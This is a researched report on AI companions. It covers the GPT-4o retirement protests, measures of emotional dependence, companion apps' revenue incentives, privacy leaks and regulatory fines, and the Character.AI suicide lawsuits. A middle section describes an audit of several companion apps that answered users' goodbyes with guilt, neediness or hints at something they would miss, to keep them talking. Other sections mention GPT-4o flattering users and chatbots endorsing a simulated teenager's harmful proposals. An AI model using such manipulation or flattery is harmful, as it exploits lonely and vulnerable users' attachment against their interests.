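GPT-4o, one of the models that generate ChatGPT's replies, was the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and withdrew it from most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February,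 which gave users 15 days' notice, one day more than Tumblr had given.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million. If the 0.1% refers to a total of that size, about 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day. The percentage understates how many would have chosen it, because only subscribers still could. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, so people who relied on GPT-4o for comfort had already lost some of that comfort.

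Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user, who called their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to contain demands for rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and a company can fix that even if it has to retire the model.

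The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. These percentages are approximate because Wu had another OpenAI model sort the posts and has not finished checking its accuracy.

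Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people affected were disabled, neurodivergent or isolated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another who said it supported people with chronic illness, disabilities and neurodivergence. These claims are plausible, given how autistic users describe ChatGPT, but posts on X come without demographic information, and Wu deliberately avoided guessing it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It studied a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI, where coping with updates and loss was one of six main topics. OpenAI could have found out by attaching a short voluntary survey to the retirement notice.

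### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a companion so heavily that losing or limiting it causes distress, or that the reliance crowds out other support. Heavy use means only spending many hours with it. Someone can also be attached to a companion, meaning they are fond of it and miss it, and still work, sleep and see friends.

Researchers measure dependence with questionnaires, many of which borrow questions about preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control from research on addiction. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* that someone who uses AI intensively to work faster can get the same score on such questions as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. Their own scale measures the two kinds of use separately, with six statements about relying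 on AI for tasks, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions," and six about AI as company, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a 20-item questionnaire from interviews with 52 emotionally involved users in China. Because 33 of these users described reacting badly when their AI was unavailable or lost its memory, one of the questionnaire's four parts measures separation anxiety. The others cover confiding, romance and how real the bond feels. Among 474 people who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative, total scores correlated at 0.44 with the share of conversation that was emotional, but only at 0.27 with daily time. Daily time therefore accounts for about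 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared), so a company that looked only at hours would be poor at spotting strong bonds.

A strong bond isn't necessarily dependence, and Chen and colleagues designed their questionnaire to be neutral about whether the bond is good or bad. Most people share private details with their friends and would be upset to lose them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, and the users rated losing their companion at 64 out of 100 and losing a pet at 75. Few people would call grief for a pet a disorder. It would be better evidence of dependence if someone stopped functioning for weeks after losing a companion, or turned down help because they had one.

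Excluded people are especially hard to assess in this way. A person whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot will probably be as devastated to lose it as they would be to lose their only friend. A high score may reflect how little other support they have, rather than unhealthy use of the chatbot. A questionnaire for this group should therefore also include questions about how many other people they could turn to, and whether that number has fallen since they began using a companion.

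### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI looks for signs of dependence in what people write rather than using questionnaires. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", which The Decoder converts into about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

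The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI warns that when a problem is rare, even an accurate test flags many people who don't have it. Suppose 0.1% of users are dependent, and the test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.08% + 0.07% = 0.15% of users, and almost half of those would be false alarms. But the test would also miss anyone who depends on ChatGPT but never writes anything that reveals it.

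The percentage also looks small because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If 5% of users came mainly for company (an invented figure) and everyone flagged were among them, the rate in that group would be 3%.

### What a company could do before changing a companion

The simplest measure is to give users notice of a change. Replika's users first learned of the change from their companions' behaviour, and many didn't know why it had happened or how long it would last. The two weeks' notice that OpenAI gave is also short for someone who needs to find other support, since getting a first appointment with a therapist can take longer. OpenAI evidently could have allowed more time, because its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could use the model in customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it.

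A notice should also say exactly what will change. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 people with AI companions to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could go back to the old version. Among those who imagined no change, offering the old version raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In a similar experiment, imagining an improvement in the companion's language skills also raised expected mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. These are reactions to imagined events, but they suggest that a vague warning can itself cause worry.

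Letting users export their companion's memories would help some people move to another service. Lai describes Jaime Banks's study of the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which some users recreated their companion elsewhere. Others thought of their companion as part of the app and grieved as if the companion had died. OpenAI moved GPT-4o users' conversations to newer models, but many users still protested. They cared about how the model replied as well as their shared history. Exported memories would also need protection from hostile relatives.

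Another option is to end the relationship gradually. A company could stop accepting new users for a model, set a final date and remind existing users as it approaches. One person in Lai's study wished they could have said goodbye. Children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, a kind of digital pet, died of neglect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that some well-kept Tamagotchis instead found a partner and left, and suggests that a happy ending like this might reduce distress. For an adult who half believes that their companion has feelings, though, a story about its new life could reinforce the belief. It would be more honest to explain the ending plainly and give them a copy of their conversations.

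The last measure is to refer users to other people. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to tell users who prefer it to real people that it is there to add to what people give them, "not replace them". In OpenAI's tests, clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. But in the company's published example, ChatGPT tells the user that they deserve connection with others without saying where to find it. Someone whom other people avoid has probably heard this before. A useful referral would name something the user can reach, such as a moderated chat group for a closeted teenager or a regular phone call for someone who can't leave home. Companies could arrange this before the final date, while users are still talking to the companion and may follow its suggestions.

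### Would this only prolong dependence?

Critics could object that if a companion is bad for people, giving them more time with it does more harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers the attachment to GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because a model attuned to users' emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. OpenAI also had to reverse an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users too much.

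Later events seem to support the objection. Users got six more months with GPT-4o, but Wu found that posts peaked around its retirement in February 2026, at a higher level than the previous August. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives. If the extra time had helped people let go, one might have expected less protest and more discussion of alternatives.

But the extra months were not a gradual ending, because OpenAI had set no final date for most of that time. Users had little reason to prepare and some reason to think that protest worked. Most people had also moved to newer models by January, and those who remained were probably more attached than average. The February peak may also reflect better organisation, and people who switched without trouble had no reason to post about it.

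The people whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI assistants became slightly less lonely, so a sudden break isn't always harmful. But they had volunteered and knew they would get access back, unlike someone who loses their main source of comfort without warning.

The objection is strongest against keeping an old version available indefinitely, which lets dependence continue. Exported memories could have the same effect if people use them to rebuild the companion elsewhere. The objection is weaker against a fixed period of notice, which delays the end by a known amount, and weakest against referral, which gives people something else to rely on. If a model is dangerous, for example because it encourages self-harm, the company should change it at once and offer help afterwards.

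A company retiring an AI companion could test how much notice is best by randomly assigning users to lose access after two weeks or three months. It would tell everyone their date at the start and give them the same referrals. Six months after each person lost access, it would ask how distressed they were and whom they now talked to. If the three-month group were no better off, the extra time would only have postponed the loss. The company should report results separately for people who had nobody else to confide in at the start.

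## How companion companies earn money: goodbye messages and private data

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, which gave people attached to the model a new reason to subscribe. Companies that sell companions depend on attachment even more, because few people would keep paying for a companion they didn't care about. These companies also store users' very private conversations, which they can use to improve their products or choose advertisements. The conversations can also leak.

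### What users pay for

Most companion apps are free to start and earn most of their revenue from subscriptions. According to Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, many also charge for romantic or sexual content, or for a companion with more personality. Some users received unsolicited voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note saying that sending one felt "a bit intimate". Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika companions bringing up sex uninvited and ignoring requests to stop. When romantic or sexual content costs extra, a companion's flirting promotes the paid version, even if nobody designed it to.

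Earnings per user vary widely. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* (2025) describes leaked purchase records in which some users had spent thousands of dollars. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a developer who single-handedly ran Seewa AI, a companion site with nearly 400 users that brought in about $100 a month, or roughly 25 cents per user.

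A company can also use conversations to improve its model. Luka, which makes Replika, has told regulators that it used people's ratings of replies and snippets of the surrounding conversations to do this.

Muldoon and Parke report an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. Character.AI did not rule out advertising in its pitch to investors when it was raising $150 million in 2023.

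### Why a user with few alternatives is worth more

Suppose a company charges $10 a month, spends $15 on marketing to attract each subscriber, and pays $1 a month for the computing each one uses. (All these figures are invented.) Over a year, the company would earn:

| | Leaves after two months | Stays all year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 | $120 |
| Marketing and computing | $17 | $27 |
| Left for the company | $3 | $93 |

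A subscriber who stays brings in six times the revenue and 31 times the profit of one who cancels after two months. If someone cancels at that point because the companion helped them make friends, the company loses $100 in revenue. A person with nobody else to talk to has less reason to cancel and may accept a price rise that would drive others away.

Muldoon and Parke call this conflict the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", because a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They point to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma. According to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, three advocacy groups alleged in a January 2025 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika was deliberately designed to make users emotionally dependent.

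This argument is about companies' incentives, and it is not evidence that isolated people stay longer. In the Character.AI survey, people with few confidants did not clearly use chatbots more than others. Many excluded people also have little money, and someone living on a disability allowance may never subscribe.

A company that sells advertising can earn money from users who don't pay. At 15 cents an hour, the level Ark Invest thought possible, someone who talked to a companion for an hour a day would bring in about $55 a year, and someone who talked for three hours a day would bring in about $164. Such a company gains from longer conversations as well as from repeat visits. Under a flat subscription, each extra hour adds to the company's computing costs and brings in no direct revenue, so the company mainly needs people to renew. The difference is smaller in practice if people who talk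 more are also more likely to renew.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, whose team had found that 15 minutes with a chatbot made people less lonely, later studied how companions respond when users try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), he and his colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently judged whether the reply was manipulative.

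On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies to goodbyes were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. It is not the text-message programme of the same name for LGBTQ teenagers.

The five apps that used emotional manipulation did so in an average of 37.4% of their replies to farewells (374 of 1,000). The paper's abstract applies this percentage to all 1,200 farewells, but the rate falls to 31% when Flourish, the sixth app, is included. The paper's general discussion puts the rate at "nearly half", which is higher than its counts support. A more recent summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives "over one-third".

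The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Others were claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physically holding the user back. A few companions continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye.

These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. But the companies may not have intended them. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell from their audit whether the replies resulted from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from something the model learned by accident. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose popular characters, and any possessive ones may be that way because their creators wanted it. Whatever the cause, a company that knows about such replies and leaves them in place is responsible for them.

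The tactic also works only on people who say goodbye. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users did, and they were more likely to do so after long conversations.

### Staying longer without enjoying it

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 people to find out whether such replies keep people talking. Everyone talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot either wished them well or used one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

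In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and an imaginary companion app's reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of the audit and both experiments. The percentages add up to more than 100, even without the sixth tactic, because some replies used several tactics.

| Reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
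|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Holds the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues say that engagement rose by up to 14 times. That is true of the number of messages, but the increase sounds more dramatic than it is because most people who got an ordinary goodbye sent no more messages. The most effective tactic, hinting at something the user would miss, kept people for an extra 82 seconds, which is trivial once but could happen every evening.

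In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the hint raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 points out of 100 after a five-minute conversation but hardly changed enjoyment. The results were similar after a 15-minute conversation, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening even though the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

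None of the experiments looked at isolated people or established relationships. Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, but few people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year might find it much harder to ignore a claim that it needs them. Or they might have seen that claim so often that they take no notice.

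Such replies may harm people who have been in abusive relationships, even if those people leave the chat at once. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of a former girlfriend who threatened to kill herself if they left.

### The tactic that users don't resent

Companies have some commercial reason to avoid the cruder tactics. People who read a reply in which the companion held the user back or claimed to need them were much more likely to say they would quit than people who read an ordinary goodbye. They were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued (37 and 31 points out of 100, against 17 for an ordinary goodbye). Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out.

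The hint about something the user would miss was the most effective at keeping people from leaving, yet it caused no clear backlash on any of these measures. The experiment may have hidden a mild dislike of the hint, because the ordinary goodbye used for comparison, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather cold and may itself have put people off the app. But if the result is right, customer dissatisfaction will not stop companies from using the tactic that works best. De Freitas says in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people don't recognise as manipulation are particularly harmful.

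People may be able to learn to resist manipulative goodbye messages. According to Harvard VPAL's summary, curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they suspected manipulation, so a warning might help.

Replika responded to the study by saying that its companion is designed to let people log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks. About two thirds of Replika's replies in the audit were consistent with this claim. Flourish's results show that a companion can let people leave every time, but one app is not enough to show that its focus on well-being is the reason.

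### Italy's case against Replika's maker

Press reports about Replika led Italy's data protection authority to issue its February 2023 order against the app, and Luka blocked access in Italy. The authority suspended the order in June, on conditions that included an updated privacy policy and better age checks.

It set out its final conclusions in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which judges Replika as it was on the day of the original order. The authority found three main violations:

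1. Luka had not identified the legal grounds on which it processed each kind of data, including the data it used to develop its model.
2. Its privacy policy was available only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data, and was misleading about whether data went to the United States.
3. It had no way of checking users' ages, although it said the service was for adults. It asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who told the chatbot that they were children.

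Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release from May 2025, says that the authority fined Luka €5 million and opened a new inquiry into how the company trained its model. By then Luka had corrected the first problem but only partly corrected the other two. A child could still get in by giving a false date of birth and changing it afterwards.

Luka told the authority that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing, and shared them only with companies it needed to run the service. It also said that it shuffled the snippets it used to develop its model and removed names, addresses and similar details from them. Those measures would stop a stranger from looking someone up, but a relative might still recognise a distinctive story about a church, a brother and a secret boyfriend.

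Of Luka's arguments, the one that matters most for excluded users concerned sensitive information, such as health or sexual orientation, which European law protects more strictly. Luka said that people who shared such information did so spontaneously and had therefore given explicit consent. This argument seems weak, because someone who tells a companion that they have HIV is looking for comfort and is probably not thinking about data processing. The authority cited the rules on sensitive data in its emergency order but did not list them among the violations in its final decision. It left the wider question of Luka's legal grounds to the new inquiry.

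Luka has appealed its fine. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the same authority had imposed on OpenAI, mostly on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains. The ruling shows that such fines may be overturned, though it doesn't settle Luka's appeal.

### Companion chats that leaked

A company that promises never to sell conversations can still fail to protect them. In 2025, two companion apps from a Hong Kong company, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, exposed millions of messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that anyone who knew how to find an unprotected server could read the messages without sophisticated hacking. The server was open from late August to mid-September.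 It also revealed users' IP addresses, which can help identify them, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*.

The researchers who found that server reported it, and it isn't clear whether anyone else copied the data. In a separate case in April 2026, someone posted records of the 106,362 registered users of MyLovely.AI, an AI girlfriend app, on a dark web forum, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026). The records linked people's email addresses to the sexual images they had asked for.

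General chatbot apps have the same problem. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how a security researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI. The data included complete chat histories and the names people had given their chatbots.

Small companies are a particular worry because a one-person business earning $100 a month can't pay for a security review, even though its users may confide as much as Replika's do.

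### What Grindr's users lost

Dating apps faced these problems before AI companions did. In 2018 Norwegian researchers found that Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, was sending users' HIV status and last test date to two companies that helped it improve the app. Grindr replied that it had never sold this information and that the companies had to keep it confidential, but it agreed to stop sharing it.

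In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner, about €6.5 million, for giving advertising companies people's location, age and gender without valid consent. These companies also learned that the people used Grindr. Grindr argued that this did not reveal anyone's sexual orientation, since anybody can join. The authority disagreed, because using Grindr strongly suggests that a person belongs to a sexual minority. An Oslo court upheld the fine in 2024.

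The dispute shows why inferences matter as much as the facts people disclose. A user may choose not to tell a companion that they are gay, but still ask how to delete their browsing history, what to wear to a certain bar, and whether their parents can see their phone's location. Someone without legal residence might never mention it, but ask which clinics don't check papers. A company could guess the secret from these questions and keep the guess in an advertising profile after the user deletes the conversation. A wrong guess can also harm the user if a hostile relative or an official believes it.

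A leaked conversation harms some people far more than others. Someone with a secure job and a supportive family may be humiliated. A closeted teenager could lose their home, an undocumented worker could be deported, and a person with a stigmatised illness could lose their job. These people may also have nobody to stay with or borrow money from afterwards.

People's private lives can be exposed without any hacking. In 2021 a senior Catholic priest in the United States resigned after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available data to link his phone to Grindr and to gay bars. Grindr said that what The Pillar described was technically infeasible.

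### Advertising based on conversations

Large AI companies have begun to use conversations for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people say to its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It chose the advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation.

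Meta says that it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to target advertisements. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see conversations, that it keeps advertisements away from discussions of health and politics, and that it does not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it.

These limits would prevent the crudest abuses, but a list of sensitive topics can't cover everything that might hurt someone. Meta's examples include neither loneliness nor immigration status. A company also has to recognise a sensitive conversation before it can exclude it, which is hard when the user avoids naming the subject.

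An advertisement can also reveal private information about someone even if the advertiser never sees their messages. If a teenager talks to a chatbot about moving to a city with a large gay community, and advertisements for its nightlife then appear on the family tablet, their parents may correctly guess that the teenager is gay. If an advertiser pays to reach people who ask about debt, it learns something about the finances of everyone who clicks.

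### Business models that weaken the incentive

With a flat subscription and no advertising, a company gets no direct reward for an extra hour of conversation and has much less reason to profile users, but it still earns more by keeping someone for years. Subscribing can also expose people, because a card payment connects a real name to the account and may appear on a statement that a parent or partner reads. Luka told the Italian authority that asking for card details would help it check ages, but someone who needs to keep a companion secret may be safer with a free account under a false name.

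If users paid only once for a device or program, its maker would have no reason to keep them talking. The maker would also have little money to run the service in later years, so users might lose their companion when the company closed it. Software that runs entirely on the user's own phone or computer partly avoids this problem. It also gives the company no conversations to sell or leak, though anyone who can unlock the device may still be able to read what was said.

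Someone other than the user can also pay, as New York does for ElliQ. This weakens the incentive to keep users talking only if the buyer stops treating heavy use as success. The buyer could instead pay a bonus when an independent survey shows that users see or call more people than before. The company would then lose no money when users talked to the companion less because they were spending time with friends.

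## Suicide risk and age limits: the Character.AI cases

Some people tell only an AI companion that they are thinking about suicide. Several families have sued AI companies over chatbots' interactions with children who later died, while some users say that a chatbot stopped their suicidal thoughts. These accounts cannot show whether companions raise or lower the overall risk of suicide.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

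Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The defendants included the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the researcher Julian De Freitas), and Google, which had rehired both men and licensed the company's technology.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's allegations. She said that within a couple of months Sewell was addicted to the app, spent more time alone in his bedroom and had quit a school basketball team. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and also to one that the app described as a licensed therapist. His parents took him to a real therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

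Garcia also objected to the app's design. It did not confirm users' ages or give them a way to report problems, and many characters insisted that they were real people. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when Sewell began to express thoughts of self-harm.

By Garcia's account, Sewell had parents who noticed that something was wrong, a therapist and, at first, a team. She was therefore describing a chatbot that displaced people already in his life. Even if every allegation is true, the case is weaker evidence about someone who had no such people to begin with.

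### What the court decided

In May 2025 the court ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether they would support a legal claim. The court therefore made no findings about what had happened to Sewell.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. The court agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. It also ruled that the app counted as a product only for claims about its design. Product status makes it easier to hold a maker responsible for defects. Garcia could therefore bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas a character expressed.

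The court also found that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so they owed users a duty of care. It let the claims against Google continue and dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

The law professor Eric Goldman strongly disagrees with the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. The second objection has some merit, because a character's claim to be human is both a design choice and dialogue, and the court's test doesn't make clear which should count. Goldman also expected that several rulings could change once the defendants presented evidence.

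In January 2026 Garcia settled with all the defendants, and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas settled too. The terms are not public. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability. No court has decided whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell's death.

### The age bar, later lawsuits and bankruptcy

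In October 2025, while these cases were still open, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It also introduced a new system for checking ages.

In another lawsuit, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app after the company had added safety measures and could not reproduce this behaviour. That is mildly reassuring, but a journalist's short test can't show how the app responds to a child who has used it for months.

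Many of the newer cases concern general assistants. Nolan describes suits against OpenAI over the deaths of a 16-year-old in California and a 23-year-old student in Texas. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for the first death. In October 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple have sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school laptop. These allegations are unproven, but they suggest that an age limit that covered only companion apps would miss much of what worries parents.

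The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers, and several American states and foreign regulators have investigated Character.AI.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection, which it blamed partly on legal and regulatory pressure. The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned users that the platform would close if nobody bought it, and linked to a list of places to find support. According to the team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder in early December, and the buyer plans to keep the platform running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts. State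 regulators are contesting the sale, and a court hearing is due later in December.

The states object mainly on privacy grounds. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors. The company still held teenagers' earlier chats after it stopped them from confiding in its characters.

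### Why neither lawsuits nor grateful users give a rate

The best-known evidence of benefit is a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), a review of research on conversational AI, mentions such reports alongside cases in which companion use was associated with self-harm.

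More than 3% of users may have felt this way, because the researchers didn't ask everyone. But suicidal thoughts often pass, and most people who have them never attempt suicide. Some of the 30 would therefore have recovered without Replika, so the 3% doesn't measure how many users it saved. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and it probably missed many people who had stopped using Replika because it upset them.

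Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they leave out any deaths the app prevented. They also don't show how many deaths to expect without the app. At an assumed rate of 8 suicides per 100,000 teenagers a year, about 168 of 2.1 million young users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised or lowered the risk by a fifth, there would be about 34 more or 34 fewer deaths. In all three scenarios, some grieving parents would find disturbing conversations on their child's phone.

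To estimate a rate, researchers would need to get consent from users and similar non-users, follow them from before the users started, and link their records of use to health records. Deaths are probably too rare to rely on alone, since detecting a rise from 8 to 9.6 per 100,000 with 80% power would take about 5.4 million people in each group. Suicide attempts are more common. If 3% of high-risk people attempted suicide in a year, detecting a rise to 3.6% would take about 14,000 people in each group.

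Character.AI's ban on users under 18 also offers a natural experiment. Users who were 17 when it began lost their companions, while users who had just turned 18 kept theirs, and the two groups were probably similar in most other ways. Researchers could compare their later emergency visits for self-harm and ask both groups whom they now confide in. The comparison would work only if the company knew users' real ages and the 17-year-olds did not move to another chatbot.

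### Young people who tell nobody else

McBain and colleagues found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, using a survey of 1,009 people that the research organisation RAND ran in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the share who had sought such help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Of these users, 63% had told nobody, and nearly 43% sought advice at least monthly. The 63% is based on only about 190 people, so the true figure could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower.

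Feeling stressed is very different from being suicidal, and the survey doesn't show how many of these young people were in danger. They weren't all cut off from help, and those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to use a chatbot. Secrecy is a problem for them too, because a clinician can't ask about an AI companion they don't know the patient is using, as apparently happened with Sewell's therapist.

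About 92% said the advice was at least somewhat helpful, though RAND's researchers caution that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. One young man described feeling empty one night and turning to ChatGPT because he had nobody to talk to. Another, estranged from their family, used it to get advice they might otherwise have asked an adult for.

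Some children also tell a chatbot about abuse. In a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, 15% of minors said they had turned to AI after a sexual interaction online. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) notes that a chatbot may be the first or only place a child discloses this, and calls for more consistent referrals to offline help.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

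Tests suggest that chatbots are unreliable with distressed teenagers. Hopelab cites a 2025 study by Clark in which every chatbot tested endorsed at least one harmful proposal from a simulated teenager.

"At least one" is a strict standard. A hypothetical chatbot that wrongly agreed with one proposal in ten would have a 47% chance of failing at least once in six attempts (1 − 0.9⁶). But a strict standard is appropriate for a companion that someone talks to every night. If it responded badly to one disclosure in a hundred, independently each time, a person who mentioned suicidal thoughts a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. An isolated person may have no friends who could tell them that the answer is wrong.

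It is harder to test how chatbots respond to hints about suicide than to direct statements. Maurich Novelli and colleagues warn that a chatbot may be unable to tell a metaphor for distress from a real emergency. A useful test would therefore include long conversations, indirect language and a user whose companion has spent weeks playing a romantic character. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. This shows that models can improve, but not how often a suicidal person gets a good answer.

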